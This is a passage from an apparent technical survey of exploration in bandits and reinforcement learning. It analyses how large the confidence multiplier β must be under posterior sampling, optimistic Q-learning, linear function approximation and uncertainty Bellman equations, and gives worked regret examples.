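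Bayes-UCBVI, which Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues (2022), in *From Dirichlet to Rubin*, introduced, applies this to MDPs. Starting from the last step of the episode and working backwards, it computes

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + quantile of Σ p(s′) V(s′)

where the probabilities p follow their Dirichlet posterior and V is the optimistic value already computed for the next step. The agent then takes the action with the highest Q. Where the next states are all worth about the same, the quantile is close to the mean, so the method adjusts to the variance without a special bonus formula. With probability at least 1 − δ, its regret is of order √(H³SAK) for large K, up to logarithms. This holds in every fixed MDP, since the Dirichlet model is only a device for computing the bound.

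The designer still has to choose the quantile level, and the theorem uses one very close to 1. For 5 states, 2 actions, episodes of 20 steps and δ = 0.05, the level after 100 visits in a run of 1,000 episodes is about 1 − 3 × 10⁻¹⁸. For a normal posterior, that would mean a β of at least 8.6. The prior adds further optimism because it contains imaginary transitions to a state with a reward of 2 per step, twice the real maximum. The theorem requires at least 114 of these transitions here, so after 100 real visits the posterior mean alone is still higher than the value any real state could have.

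Tiapkin and colleagues tested Bayes-UCBVI on a grid of five connected rooms with 129 states. A small reward in the leftmost room can distract the agent from a large one in the rightmost. Averaged over four runs, it had much lower regret than UCBVI. A variant that approximates the quantile from random reweightings of past data performed about as well as PSRL. Optimism can therefore perform well when the upper bounds follow the posterior closely.

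For Atari games, they compared an ensemble of ten value functions with bootstrapped DQN, which picks one ensemble member at random and follows it for an episode. Over 57 games and three runs, the two methods had similar median scores of about 0.7, where 1 is human performance. An ensemble this small can't represent a high quantile, because the largest of ten samples lies on average at the 91% quantile. Estimating the quantile at the theorem's level from samples would require more than 10¹⁷ of them.

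### The multiplier returns as a width

Posterior sampling has no β, but it depends on the width of the posterior. If the agent assumes too little noise, its samples vary too little. The natural remedy is to widen the posterior, which amounts to raising β. Osband and Van Roy found PSRL robust on a ten-state chain when they varied the prior and the assumed noise over several orders of magnitude. It failed only when the agent assumed far too little noise and so became certain too soon, and then only in some runs.

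Proofs for fixed MDPs often widen the posterior deliberately. Agrawal and Jia (2017), in *Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning*, divide the transition counts by a factor κ that grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. With κ = 10, counts of 80 and 20 become 8 and 2, apart from a small addition, and the posterior standard deviation rises from 0.04 to 0.12, so √κ acts as the multiplier β. They also draw many samples for each state and action and let the planner use the most favourable, which restores optimism. Kone and Jamieson (2026), in *Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes*, likewise sample from a posterior with an explicit inflation parameter, but their agent aims to identify the best policy in as few episodes as possible, regardless of the reward it loses while learning.

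The width is even more clearly a design choice in Q-learning, where the agent has no model to sample. *Q-Learning with Posterior Sampling* (Agrawal, Agrawal and Azati, 2026) gives each Q-value a normal posterior with variance σ²/n after n visits. If each observed target were the true Q-value plus noise of variance σ², Bayes' rule would move the mean 1/n of the way to the target, which is an ordinary Q-learning update. But the targets don't meet this condition, because each one includes the agent's own estimate for the next state.

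This makes optimism hard to maintain. Suppose a sampled value at the last step has a 16% probability of being at least the true value. The step before is optimistic only if its own sample and the next value are both high enough, which happens about 2.5% of the time. Over 20 steps, the probability falls to about 10⁻¹⁶. PSQL, the algorithm with a guarantee, therefore computes targets from the highest of several samples but acts on a single sample per action. Its regret is of order H²√(SAT), a factor of H above the lower bound.

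In the proof, the variance of each sample is

64 H³ log(KH/δ) / (n + 1)

For 1,000 episodes of 32 steps and δ = 0.05, the proof's formula gives a standard deviation of about 5,300/√(n + 1). The experiments used 0.14/√n times the highest possible value, which was about 1. Even after adjusting for the smaller rewards in the experiments, the proof's standard deviation is more than a thousand times larger than the one used there. Agrawal and colleagues tuned the constant and report that all the algorithms they tested were sensitive to such constants.

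After tuning, both versions of the method had clearly lower regret than Q-learning with a confidence bonus, on random chains and on four-by-four grids with holes. The simpler version, which uses single samples throughout and has no proof, did better than PSQL. These results support random exploration over bonuses, but they don't show that a tuned parameter is unnecessary.

Even a correct posterior does not always lead to the right amount of exploration. With one pull left in the two-arm example, the Bayes-optimal choice is A, but the sampling agent still takes B 36% of the time and gives up 0.07 in expected reward. It would take B just as often with a million pulls left, because the posterior does not depend on the time remaining.

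### Large models and VAPOR

Drawing a sample is easy when the posterior has a convenient form, such as a table of Dirichlet counts. Tarbouriech and colleagues note that PSRL needs an explicit distribution over models, which requires too much computation in large problems. Deep-learning versions usually pick a member of an ensemble instead, so the quality of their exploration depends on how well the ensemble approximates a posterior.

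Results on small problems vary as well. PSRL solved all of Osband and Van Roy's chains, but Ma and Lee found in 2025 that it scaled poorly on DeepSea, a similar task. Part of the difference may be due to the episode limit, since Osband and Van Roy allowed up to ten million episodes.

VAPOR, the method that Tarbouriech and colleagues propose, replaces random draws with a single optimisation. For every state and action, they consider the posterior probability that the optimal policy goes there. PSRL's visits match these probabilities on average. VAPOR approximates them by choosing visit probabilities λ(s, a) that maximise

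Σ λ(s, a) [μ(s, a) + σ(s, a) √(−2 log λ(s, a))]

where μ and σ describe the reward. The square root plays the part of β, but the optimisation determines it separately for each state and action. It is 1.2 for a visit probability of 50%, 2.1 for 10% and 3.0 for 1%, so the less often the plan goes somewhere, the larger the multiplier. For the two arms, the solution is to pull A 55% of the time with a multiplier of 1.09 and B 45% of the time with a multiplier of 1.26. VAPOR therefore tries B somewhat more often than posterior sampling does.

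When the transitions are also unknown, VAPOR plans with their average and adds the uncertainty about them to σ. Its Bayesian regret is then of order H√(SAT) under independent priors. On DeepSea, VAPOR needed fewer episodes than PSRL as the grid grew, averaged over ten runs.

For Atari games, Tarbouriech and colleagues used a simplified version that trains a neural-network policy. It computes σ from an ensemble of reward predictors, adds σ to the reward with a multiplier of 1, and encourages random actions where σ is large. Over 57 games and five runs, it needed about half as many frames as the same agent without these additions to reach that agent's best score. It needed about two-thirds as many frames as an agent with a fixed incentive for random actions.

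## How uncertainty adds up over many steps in model-free learning

An agent that adds βσ to a long-run value, or samples that value, needs an estimate of σ, the value's uncertainty. A model-free agent observes only one reward and one next state at a time, so it has to combine its uncertainty about single steps to estimate σ.

Suppose a plan has 100 steps, and the expected reward of each step has a posterior standard deviation σ of 0.1. An agent that earns a bonus of σ at every step gets a total bonus of 100 × 0.1 = 10. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel. Their variances add, so the total has variance 100 × 0.01 = 1 and a standard deviation of 1. At β = 2, the agent values the plan at 20 above its mean if it adds standard deviations, and at 2 above if it adds variances.

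If the errors at H steps are independent and have equal standard deviations, adding those standard deviations overstates the total uncertainty by a factor of √H, because independent errors partly cancel. Osband and Van Roy's argument for posterior sampling relies on this cancellation. The model-free methods with the best-known guarantees still add standard deviations.

### A bonus in every update

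Q-learning keeps a table of Q-values. After each step it moves one entry towards the reward just received plus the estimated value of the next state. Jin, Bubeck and colleagues (2018), in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*, add a bonus to this target. Episodes last H steps, rewards lie between 0 and 1, every Q-value starts at H, and the agent always takes the action with the highest Q. The update is

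Q(s, a) ← (1 − α_t) Q(s, a) + α_t [r + V(s′) + b_t]

b_t = c √(H³ι/t), α_t = (H + 1)/(H + t)

where t counts the visits to the pair at that step of the episode, ι = log(SAT/δ), and c is an unspecified constant. With 1/√t in the role of σ, the multiplier is β = c√(H³ι). It comes to about 350c for 5 states, 2 actions, 1,000 episodes of 20 steps and δ = 0.05. Since V(s′) already contains the bonuses of later steps, the estimate at the start of an episode includes a bonus for every step that follows.

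Two of the three factors of H under the square root come from the range of the values, because an average of t observations between 0 and H has an error of order H√(ι/t). The third factor comes from the learning rate. A rate of 1/t would give all past updates equal weight, including early ones that used poor estimates of V(s′). With Jin and colleagues' rate and H = 10, the last 100 of 1,000 updates carry about 68% of the weight and the first 500 carry 0.05%. This weighting makes the average about as noisy as one of 170 equally weighted observations instead of 1,000, so the bonus has to be larger.

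In return, this learning rate limits how much errors grow. An error in the value of a next state enters all later updates with a total weight of 1 + 1/H, so over H steps it grows by a factor of at most (1 + 1/H)^H, which is below 2.72. With a rate of 1/t, the total weight would keep growing with the number of visits, and the regret bound would grow exponentially with H.

The resulting regret is of order √(H⁴SAT), which matches PSQL, the posterior-sampling version of Q-learning, and is a factor of H above the lower bound. Using a bonus based on the observed variance of next-state values, as in UCBVI, removes a factor of √H. For 20-step episodes, this reduces the gap to the lower bound from a factor of 20 to about 4.5. But the improved bound has an extra term of order √(H⁹S³A³). With 5 states and 2 actions, this term is about 23 million, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is more than the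 total reward the agent could collect in a million episodes.

Jin and colleagues show that without a bonus, Q-learning with initial estimates of zero and occasional random actions can need A^(H/2) episodes to find a reward that only one sequence of H/2 actions reaches. This number grows exponentially with H, as it does on DeepSea.

Later versions of optimistic Q-learning reach the optimal regret rate by reducing the variance of the updates, but Chen and colleagues note that they need an extremely long burn-in period first. No one yet knows whether a model-free method can be optimal in all regimes and still use less memory than a model-based one. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 20 steps, a table of Q-values has 200,000 entries, while a full set of transition probabilities has 200 million. *Provably Efficient and Agile Randomized Q-Learning* (2025) reviews methods without a bonus, such as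 RandQL, which explores by randomising its learning rates and has regret of the same order as Jin and colleagues' simplest version.

### LSVI-UCB and the regression bonus

Visit counts help little when the agent almost never sees the same state twice. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes each state–action pair by a list φ(s, a) of d known features. It assumes that expected rewards and transition probabilities are linear in φ, which makes the Q-function of every policy linear in φ too. The tabular setting is the special case with one feature for each state–action pair.

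Before each episode, their algorithm, LSVI-UCB, works backwards from the last step. At each step it fits weights w by regularised least squares to the targets r + max Q(s′, a′) from all past episodes. It then sets

Q(s, a) = min{wᵀφ + β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), H}, with Λ = I + Σ φφᵀ

The square root has the same form as in the elliptical bonus for language models. In a Bayesian linear regression where the noise and each weight's prior both have variance s², it equals the posterior standard deviation divided by s, so the bonus is β/s times that standard deviation.

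Suppose there are two features, and the agent has seen φ = (1, 0) 24 times and φ = (0, 1) 3 times. The square root is 0.2 for the first and 0.5 for the second, as for the two arms of the bandit. For an untried action with φ = (0.6, 0.8), the square root is 0.42, which is closer to 0.5 because the action puts more weight on the second feature, which the agent has seen less often.

This is not a true posterior over Q. The targets contain the agent's own estimates for the next step, bonuses included, and these change from one episode to the next. The proof has to make up for this through the multiplier, which is

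β = c d H √ι, with ι = log(2dT/δ)

β contains a factor of H because the targets can be as large as H. If the value function were fixed in advance, the bound would contain only √d, since noise can enter in d independent directions. But the agent computed the next step's value function from the same data, so the bound has to hold for every value function the algorithm might produce. Each of these depends on d weights and on the d-by-d matrix in the bonus. Because the matrix has d² entries, a union bound over a fine grid of these functions puts a term of order d² under the square root, which makes β proportional to d instead of √d.

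For d = 10, 1,000 episodes of 20 steps, and δ = 0.05, β is about 800c. Even at c = 1, every bonus would be at least 25 throughout the run, which is more than the maximum possible value of 20.

With this β, backward induction shows that the Q-values are optimistic relative to those of the best policy, in every state and at every step, because the bonus at each step only has to cover that step's regression error. Regret is of order √(d³H³T) and does not depend on the number of states.

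*Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) uses weighted regression and a variance-based bonus to improve this to the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors. Its original proof had a flaw in the construction of the optimistic values. Two other groups pointed out the flaw, and the corrected version uses a construction from one of them.

If the features describe the world only approximately, β also has to cover an error that more data cannot reduce. Let ζ be the largest error in the rewards and transition probabilities. Jin and colleagues add a term to β that grows with the square root of the number of episodes, and regret over T steps increases by about ζdHT. With d = 10, H = 20 and ζ = 0.01, the increase is about 2 per step, twice the largest possible reward, so the guarantee is informative only when ζ is much smaller.

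### The uncertainty Bellman equation

O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2018), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, pass variances back through time and take the square root once, at the end. For a fixed policy π, they solve

u(s, a) = ν(s, a) + Σ π(a′ | s′) P_b(s′ | s, a) u(s′, a′)

where the sum runs over next states and actions, and the local uncertainty is

ν(s, a) = σ_R²(s, a) + Q_max² Σ σ_P²(s′ | s, a) / P_b(s′ | s, a)

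Q_max is the largest magnitude a Q-value can have. The equation has the same form as the ordinary Bellman equation for a fixed policy, with ν in place of the reward, so an agent can learn u with the methods it already uses for Q. The theorem states that u is at least the posterior variance of the policy's Q-value in every state.

The proof expresses the Q-value of a model drawn from the posterior as the reward plus the average value of the next state. The error in the reward is independent of the error in the next-state term, so their variances add. In the next-state term, Jensen's inequality bounds the square of the average by the average of the squares. The error at each next state then splits into an error in its probability and an error in its value. Independence removes the cross term, and Q_max bounds the value that multiplies the probability error.

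These steps assume that mean rewards lie within known limits, that the agent never visits a state twice in an episode, and that the posterior treats different state–action pairs as independent. An MDP with loops can meet the second assumption if each state becomes H separate states, one for each step, but the agent must then learn each copy separately or give up the independence assumption.

The bound can be very loose. Suppose an action leads with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 to two states whose values differ by 1. With a Dirichlet posterior, n visits and Q_max = 20, the transition part of ν is 400/(n + 1), while the posterior variance of the expected next value is 0.16/(n + 1). The standard deviation is therefore too large by a factor of 50. In this case the equation combines uncertainty across steps well, but the local estimates it starts from are much too large.

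O'Donoghue and colleagues illustrate the gain from adding variances instead of standard deviations with a choice between a single reward of variance σ² and a chain of H rewards, each of variance σ²/H. After n trials of each option, both totals have posterior variance σ²/n. If the agent adds standard deviations, the chain's bonus is √H times as large, and the agent has to try the chain H times as often before the bonuses are equal. A smaller β does not correct this imbalance, because it shrinks both bonuses by the same factor.

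In a simulation with H = 10, where the single reward was the better option, the agent that used the uncertainty Bellman equation had much lower regret over 500 runs than the other agent. However, the agents differed in more than how they added up uncertainty, because the first used random draws and the second used a bonus.

### The Atari result of 2018

For Atari games, O'Donoghue and colleagues computed the local uncertainty as φᵀΣφ, where φ is the output of the network's last hidden layer and Σ plays the part of Λ⁻¹. A second output of the network learned u. The agent then chose the action with the highest

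Q(s, a) + βz√u(s, a)

with a new standard normal z for each action at each step, and β = 0.01 in all games. This exploration rule replaced the occasional random actions of DQN, a well-known deep Q-learning agent, and improved its score in 51 of 57 games.

| Method | Median score, % of human | Games above human level |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 79 | 21 |
| DQN with a reward bonus | 77 | 24 |
| Uncertainty Bellman equation, 1-step | 95 | 26 |
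| Uncertainty Bellman equation, 150-step | 126 | 35 |

The result is now mainly of historical interest, as stronger versions of DQN already existed in 2018. The comparison between the reward bonus and the 1-step method is the closest test of how to add up uncertainty, because both use the same local uncertainty. But the exploration rules differed here too, as the agent with the bonus still took random actions. The 150-step version passes information about uncertainty back faster, and no version of the reward bonus had that advantage.

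O'Donoghue and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions fail in these games. States can recur, the policy keeps changing, and the network solves the equation only approximately. The experiments therefore support learning long-run uncertainty as a heuristic, but they do not test the theorem.

### An equation for the variance itself

Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions*, replace the upper bound with an equation whose solution is the posterior variance. They build on a tighter bound that Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2020, which uses the estimated values of the next states instead of Q_max. For known rewards, the new equation is

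U(s) = γ²(w(s) − g(s)) + γ² Σ π(a | s) P_b(s′ | s, a) U(s′)

The term w(s) is the variance of the expected next value that results from uncertainty about the transitions, with the next states' values held at their posterior means. Without g(s), the equation gives Zhou and colleagues' bound. The new term is

g(s) = average over the posterior of Var(V(s′) − V̄(s′))

where V is the value function in one sampled model, V̄ is the posterior mean value, and the variance is over the next states in that model.

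A small example shows why the subtraction is necessary. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to two states, the agent knows these probabilities, and the values of the two states have independent posterior variances of 1. The expected next value is the average of the two values, so its variance is ¼ + ¼ = ½. The older equations pass back the average of the two variances, which is 1. Here w is 0 and g is ½, so the local uncertainty w − g is −½. A variance can't be negative, but adding this term to the average of 1 gives the correct variance of ½.

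The correction disappears when both the transitions and the policy are deterministic, or when the agent already knows the next states' values. In Luis and colleagues' four-state example, the bound is 21.3 and the true variance is 15.7, so the bound is 36% too high. β multiplies the standard deviation, which the bound overestimates by only 16%.

The equation is exact only if no state recurs within an episode and the transition probabilities of different states are independent. Outside these conditions the solution can become negative, so Luis and colleagues usually set negative local uncertainties to zero. With this change, the solution lies between the true variance and the older bound under the original assumptions.

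### What Luis and colleagues' experiments showed

Luis and colleagues sampled five models from the posterior, estimated the variance from them, and chose the policy with the highest mean value plus β standard deviations, with β = 1. They compared their equation with Zhou and colleagues' bound, with the plain variance of the five models' Q-values, and with posterior sampling (PSRL).

On deterministic DeepSea grids of up to 40 by 40, their method found the treasure soonest and had the lowest regret, averaged over five runs. All three optimistic methods learned faster than PSRL. The correction can matter even here, because the agent isn't told that the task is deterministic and its sampled models contain random transitions. The method also had the lowest regret in a grid of seven rooms where moves fail 5% of the time, although the theory does not apply there because agents can revisit cells.

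The differences were smaller in continuous control. In one task, the agent swings up a pendulum, is penalized for effort, and earns a reward only when the pendulum is near the top. SAC, which explores through a random policy, learned to do nothing. Luis and colleagues' agent did better than the one with the older bound at all three noise levels, but an agent that averaged its Q-functions and used no bonus also performed strongly. The same was true on three simulated walking tasks, and Luis and colleagues say they cannot make broad claims from these results.

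Raising β from 1 to 3 on DeepSea increased regret for every method, so a more accurate variance did not remove the need to choose β.

### When the steps share their errors

Variances add when the errors are independent. If the errors of any two steps in the 100-step plan have a correlation of 0.1, the variance of the total is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9, and its standard deviation is 3.3. The errors do not cancel at all if every step depends on the same unknown number, such as a single slip probability, or if the agent passes through the same uncertain state 100 times.

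| Errors in the 100 steps | True σ of the total | Adding standard deviations | Adding variances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Correlation of 0.1 | 3.3 | 10 | 1 |
| Identical | 10 | 10 | 1 |

Adding standard deviations never understates the uncertainty of a fixed H-step plan, but adding variances can understate it by a factor of √H. The risk is greatest when the prior links different parts of the world, which is also when a posterior is most useful compared with a visit count. A neural network links its predictions in the same way, because one error in its weights affects many states.

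### A fixed policy and the best policy

Both variance equations describe the value of one policy chosen in advance, but optimism concerns the value of the best policy, which the agent does not yet know.

In a variant of the 100-step plan, each step offers two actions. Each action's expected reward has posterior mean 0 and σ = 0.1, and all errors are independent. Any fixed sequence of actions still has a total with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best sequence takes the better action at every step. The larger of the two expected rewards averages 0.056, so the best total averages 5.6, with a standard deviation of 0.8.

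Suppose the agent can either enter this chain or take a guaranteed reward of 3. If it adds variances and uses β = 2, it scores every sequence at 2 and never enters, although it could earn 5.6 on average in the chain after learning. If it adds standard deviations and uses β = 1, it scores the chain at 10 and enters. An agent that samples a whole model and plans in it would enter in more than 99.9% of episodes. With O'Donoghue and colleagues' random draws and a multiplier of 1, the agent would enter only about once in 740 episodes, because the draws have the spread of a single policy's value.

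The worst-case lower bound leads to the same conclusion. In an episode of H steps, the variances of the next-state values add up to at most H². The square root of their sum is therefore at most H, but the sum of their square roots can reach H√H. A bonus based on the smaller figure cannot guarantee optimism with only a logarithmic multiplier, because regret over K episodes would then be of order √(H²SAK), below the lower bound of √(H³SAK) for MDPs whose rules change from step to step. UCBVI adds a standard deviation at every step and still matches the lower bound, so the extra √H is sometimes necessary.

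*Dynamic Mean Field Programming* (Stamatescu, 2023) finds a similar difference between fixed and optimal policies. The analysis covers very large MDPs in which every state can lead to every other with similar probability, and it relies on a conjecture about how the values concentrate. Its equations for the distribution of Q-values are exact for a fixed policy but require approximations once the agent takes a maximum over actions.

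In that setting, averaging over many next states removes nearly all uncertainty about the future, leaving only the uncertainty about the immediate reward. Exploration then reduces to a separate bandit problem in each state. With equal reward variances and γ = 0.9, Zhou and colleagues' bound would still overstate the standard deviation by a factor of about 2.3. The flat prior that produces this result is realistic mainly at the start of learning, because in most MDPs each state leads to only a few others.

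### The same β under two rules

β sets the width of the interval at each step when the agent adds standard deviations, and the width of the interval around the long-run value when it adds variances. For 100 equal and independent steps, β = 1 under the first rule gives the same bonus as β = 10 under the second. This conversion factor depends on the problem. In an endless task with γ = 0.99 and independent errors of equal size, it is about 14, because variances shrink by γ² at each step. If the errors are identical across steps, β = 1 on each step gives one standard deviation of the total.

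Tuned multipliers are also hard to compare. In the Atari experiments, the best multiplier was 0.1 for the reward bonus and 0.01 for the uncertainty Bellman equation. If the local standard deviation were the same everywhere and γ were 0.99, the long-run term would be 10 times that standard deviation for the reward bonus and 0.07 times for the uncertainty Bellman equation. The multipliers differ by a factor of 10, but the long-run terms would differ by a factor of about 140. The agents also use these terms differently, because the reward bonus is added to the value directly, while the uncertainty Bellman equation's term is multiplied by a random number.

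Luis and colleagues' β = 1 also needs conversion. On an N-by-N DeepSea grid, they updated the posterior as if each transition had occurred N times, to speed up learning. On the largest grid, this shrinks σ by a factor of about 6 once the data outweigh the prior, so their β corresponds to about 0.16 with the ordinary posterior.

How the required β depends on the horizon also differs between the two methods. In the chain with two actions per step, an agent that adds standard deviations needs β = 0.56 to reach the average value of the best policy, however long the chain is. An agent that adds variances needs β = 5.6 for 100 steps and 18 for 1,000. If there are no choices along the way, the agent that adds variances can use the same β at any length, while the bonus of the agent that adds standard deviations becomes too large by a factor of √H, where H is the number of steps.

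## How large β has to be

How an agent adds up uncertainty determines what β multiplies, but not how large β should be. Most proofs require a β large enough to keep the estimates optimistic in every round, but much smaller values do best in experiments. A two-armed problem with one unknown number shows what can go wrong when β is too small.

### Dropping the better arm for good

Arm A pays a known 0.5 in every round. Arm B pays 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing, so it is better by 0.1 per round. The agent does not know this probability and starts from a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1). If B fails k times in a row, its posterior is Beta(1, k + 1), with

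μ = 1/(k + 2)

σ = √((k + 1)/(k + 3)) / (k + 2)

At the start μ is 0.5 and σ is 0.29, so any positive β makes the agent try B. After one failure, μ is 0.33 and σ is 0.24. At β = 0.5, B's score is then 0.45 and the agent switches to A. The agent already knows how much reward A gives, so pulling A changes neither score and the agent never tries B again.

In general, the agent stops choosing B if its first k tries of B all fail and β is below (k/2)√((k + 3)/(k + 1)). This threshold is 0.71 for one failure, 1.29 for two, 1.84 for three and 2.37 for four.

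| β | Opening failures that make the agent drop B | Chance of that opening | Chance of dropping B within 20 pulls of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.026 | 0.043 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.004 | 0.0055 |

The last column is higher because B can also start with a success or two and then fail often enough that the agent drops it. In this problem, an agent that drops B early loses about 1,000 over 10,000 rounds, while one that stays with B loses nothing.

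The risk is larger still without any bonus. The lecture slides *Multi-Armed Bandits* show that a greedy agent that starts with no knowledge of either arm loses at least 0.02 per round on average when the arms' success probabilities are 0.6 and 0.5. This is because there is a 20% chance that the better arm fails on its first pull while the other succeeds.

### How a growing β brings the agent back

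Suppose β rises with the round number t as √(2 log t), which is 2.1 in round 10, 3.0 in round 100 and 3.7 in round 1,000. While the agent ignores B, B's μ and σ stay fixed but its bonus grows, so B's score eventually passes 0.5 and the agent tries B again, however often B has failed. If B fails every time, the agent stops choosing B after the third failure and tries it again in rounds 6, 17, 65, 326 and 2,114.

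Pulling B more often reduces the agent's reward when B really is worse. If B's success probability is 0.4 and the observed frequency stays close to that, the agent pulls B about 24β² times before B's score falls to 0.5. At a constant β = 2, the agent stops pulling B after 96 pulls and a loss of 9.6. With the growing β, it pulls B about 330 times by round 1,000 and 660 times by round one million, for losses of 33 and 66.

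If B is equally likely to be the good arm or the bad one, the constant β = 2 has the lower average loss for roughly the first 8,000 rounds. After that, the growing β does better, because the 4.3% of runs in which the constant β drops the good arm keep losing 0.1 per round. By round one million, those runs add about 4,300 to the constant β's average loss when B is good.

Even with the growing β, the expected loss from waiting keeps increasing with each straight failure of the good arm. Each further failure multiplies the probability of the streak by 0.4, but it multiplies the waiting time by 3, then 4, 5 and 6.5. The waiting time grows this fast because the Beta posterior's σ shrinks like 1/k after k straight failures, instead of 1/√k. σ shrinks similarly under EUBRL's Normal-Gamma prior when rewards are identical.

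Audibert, Munos and Szepesvári (2007), in *Tuning Bandit Algorithms in Stochastic Environments*, deal with this problem in UCB-V, an algorithm whose bonus uses the observed variance V of an arm's rewards. For rewards between 0 and 1, the bonus after n pulls is

√(2VE/n) + 3cE/n, with E = ζ log t

An arm that has only failed has V = 0, so only the second term can make the agent try it again. With c = 1 and ζ = 1.2, that term exceeds 0.5 from round 3 even for an arm with seven failures. But it also makes the bonus much larger for ordinary arms. In round 1,000, an arm with 100 pulls and a success rate of 0.4 gets 0.20 from the first term and 0.25 from the second. If c is too small, expected regret can grow as a power of the number of rounds instead of logarithmically.

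### The exploration constant of UCB1

The classical results on how fast β must grow concern UCB1, which Auer and colleagues published in 2002. It has no prior. For rewards between 0 and 1, it pulls each arm once and then chooses the one with the highest

average reward + √(ρ log t / n)

where n is the number of pulls of the arm and ρ is 2. For an arm that pays 0 or 1 with equal probability, the average has a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), so this bonus corresponds to β = 2√(ρ log t).

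By Hoeffding's inequality, an average of n rewards falls short of the true mean by more than this bonus with probability at most t^(−2ρ). The key question is whether these probabilities have a finite sum over an infinite run.

| ρ | β in round 1,000 | Bound on the failure probability in round t | Sum over a million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.4 | 1/t⁴ | 1.1 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 1/t² | 1.6 |
| 0.6 | 4.1 | 1/t^1.2 | 5.3 |
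| 0.5 | 3.7 | 1/t | 14 |
| 0.25 | 2.6 | 1/√t | 2,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 1/t^0.2 | 79,000 |

The sum stays finite for ρ above ½, grows like log t at ½ and grows like a power of t below ½. Proofs of logarithmic regret took some years to reach this threshold. In *Regret lower bounds and extended Upper Confidence Bounds policies* (2011), Salomon, Audibert and El Alaoui credit the journal version of the UCB-V work, *Exploration-exploitation tradeoff using variance estimates in multi-armed bandits* (2009), with proving it for ρ above 1, and Bubeck's 2010 doctoral thesis with extending the result to ρ above ½.

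Above the threshold, a smaller constant is better on average. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) uses a constant α equal to 2ρ and gives regret of order (α/2) log n after n rounds for any α above 1. By this formula, the regret with ρ just above ½ is about a quarter of the regret with UCB1's original ρ = 2. According to the survey, no algorithm can improve on the constant in the limit as α approaches 1.

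Below the threshold, Salomon and colleagues prove that there are problems where expected regret grows roughly like n^(1−2ρ). Their proof uses the same kind of lock-in as the Beta example. One arm gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the other always gives ½ − Δ. Suppose the first arm's average reward over its first (ρ/Δ) log n pulls is below ½ − Δ − √Δ. Its bonus is then at most √Δ, even in the last round, so the agent does not pull it again. This happens with probability about n^(−2ρ) when Δ is small. The agent then loses Δ in nearly all the n rounds, so expected regret grows roughly like n · n^(−2ρ) = n^(1−2ρ).

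A small ρ still has an advantage in easy problems. If each arm always gives the same reward and the two rewards differ by Δ, regret is at most (ρ/Δ) log n + 1. For Δ = 0.2 and a million rounds, this bound is about 139 for ρ = 2 and 8 for ρ = 0.1. Ideally, an agent would use a small ρ only in such problems, but Salomon and colleagues prove that no policy can reliably identify which of two algorithms suits its problem.

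They also show that a policy generally gains little by accepting such bad cases. Under the classical lower bound, a policy must pull an inferior arm a number of times proportional to log n. If its regret may grow like n^a in the hardest problems, that minimum is only multiplied by 1 − a. A policy that accepts √n growth in some problems can therefore at most halve the minimum exploration required in others.

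### How often a run goes badly wrong

An algorithm with logarithmic expected regret can still have very bad runs. Audibert and colleagues were, as far as they knew, the first to analyse this risk for upper-confidence methods. With two arms and the usual logarithmic bonus, they found that the distribution of regret has two peaks, one at a multiple of log n and one at a multiple of Δn. In runs at the second peak, the best arm started badly and the agent rarely chose it for most of the run. The probability of such a run falls only as a power of n, unless the best arm's reward always exceeds the second-best arm's mean reward. More exploration makes the second peak smaller but raises expected regret, and they advise exploring more where risk matters.

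Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, study algorithms tuned for the lowest possible expected regret. The regret of these algorithms has the tail of a truncated Cauchy distribution, so the probability that it exceeds x falls only like 1/x until x reaches the largest possible regret. Summing 1/x from 1 to n, the number of rounds, gives roughly log n, so expected regret can still be logarithmic. However, the average squared regret grows in proportion to n, so the standard deviation grows like the square root of n. After a million rounds, log n is about 14 and the square root of n is 1,000.

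Fan and Glynn also show that these algorithms can do much worse than the theory predicts if the assumed reward distributions are slightly wrong. The failure probabilities in UCB1 suggest why. With β = √(2 log t) and normal noise, the failure probability is about 1/t, which is right at the threshold. If the noise's standard deviation is 1.5 times what the agent assumes, the probability becomes t^(−0.44), and its sum over a million rounds rises from 14 to about 3,900. A larger β gives the agent some margin for such errors. Fan and Glynn prove a sharp trade-off between the amount of exploration and how quickly the tail falls.

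Audibert and colleagues also consider PAC-UCB, a variant whose bonus depends on how many times the agent has pulled an arm but not on the round number. The designer chooses a failure probability at the start. If no failure occurs, total regret stays bounded however long the agent runs. A failure can be permanent, as in the Beta example, because the bonus doesn't grow for an arm the agent isn't pulling. When the designer knows that the run will last n rounds, a failure probability of 1/n keeps regret logarithmic in all but about one in n runs. For the standard growing bonus, their bound on the probability of a worse result falls only like a power of 1/log n. They conjecture that knowing the length of the run is a significant advantage.

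### Trading expected regret against the tail in MDPs

Khodadadian and Moharrami (2025), in *Tail Distribution of Regret in Optimistic Reinforcement Learning*, extend this analysis to MDPs with episodes of H steps. They plan as UCBVI does but replace the logarithm in the bonus with a power of the number of episodes K. After n visits to a state–action pair at step h, counted from 0, the bonus is

(H − h − 1) √((0.35 S + mK^α) / n)

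where S is the number of states, m is a positive constant and α is between 0 and 1. (They write μ for m, and 0.35 is ½ log 2, rounded.) A second version, for agents that do not know K in advance, uses the number of the current episode instead.

For 5 states, 2 actions, 10,000 episodes of 20 steps and m = 1, the first-step multiplier on 1/√n is 65 when α = 0.25. The usual logarithmic bonus, √(log(KSAH)/n) times the same range, gives 72. So at this length the power of K produces no more exploration than the usual bonus, but it grows faster than the logarithm as K increases. With α = 0.5, the multiplier is 190.

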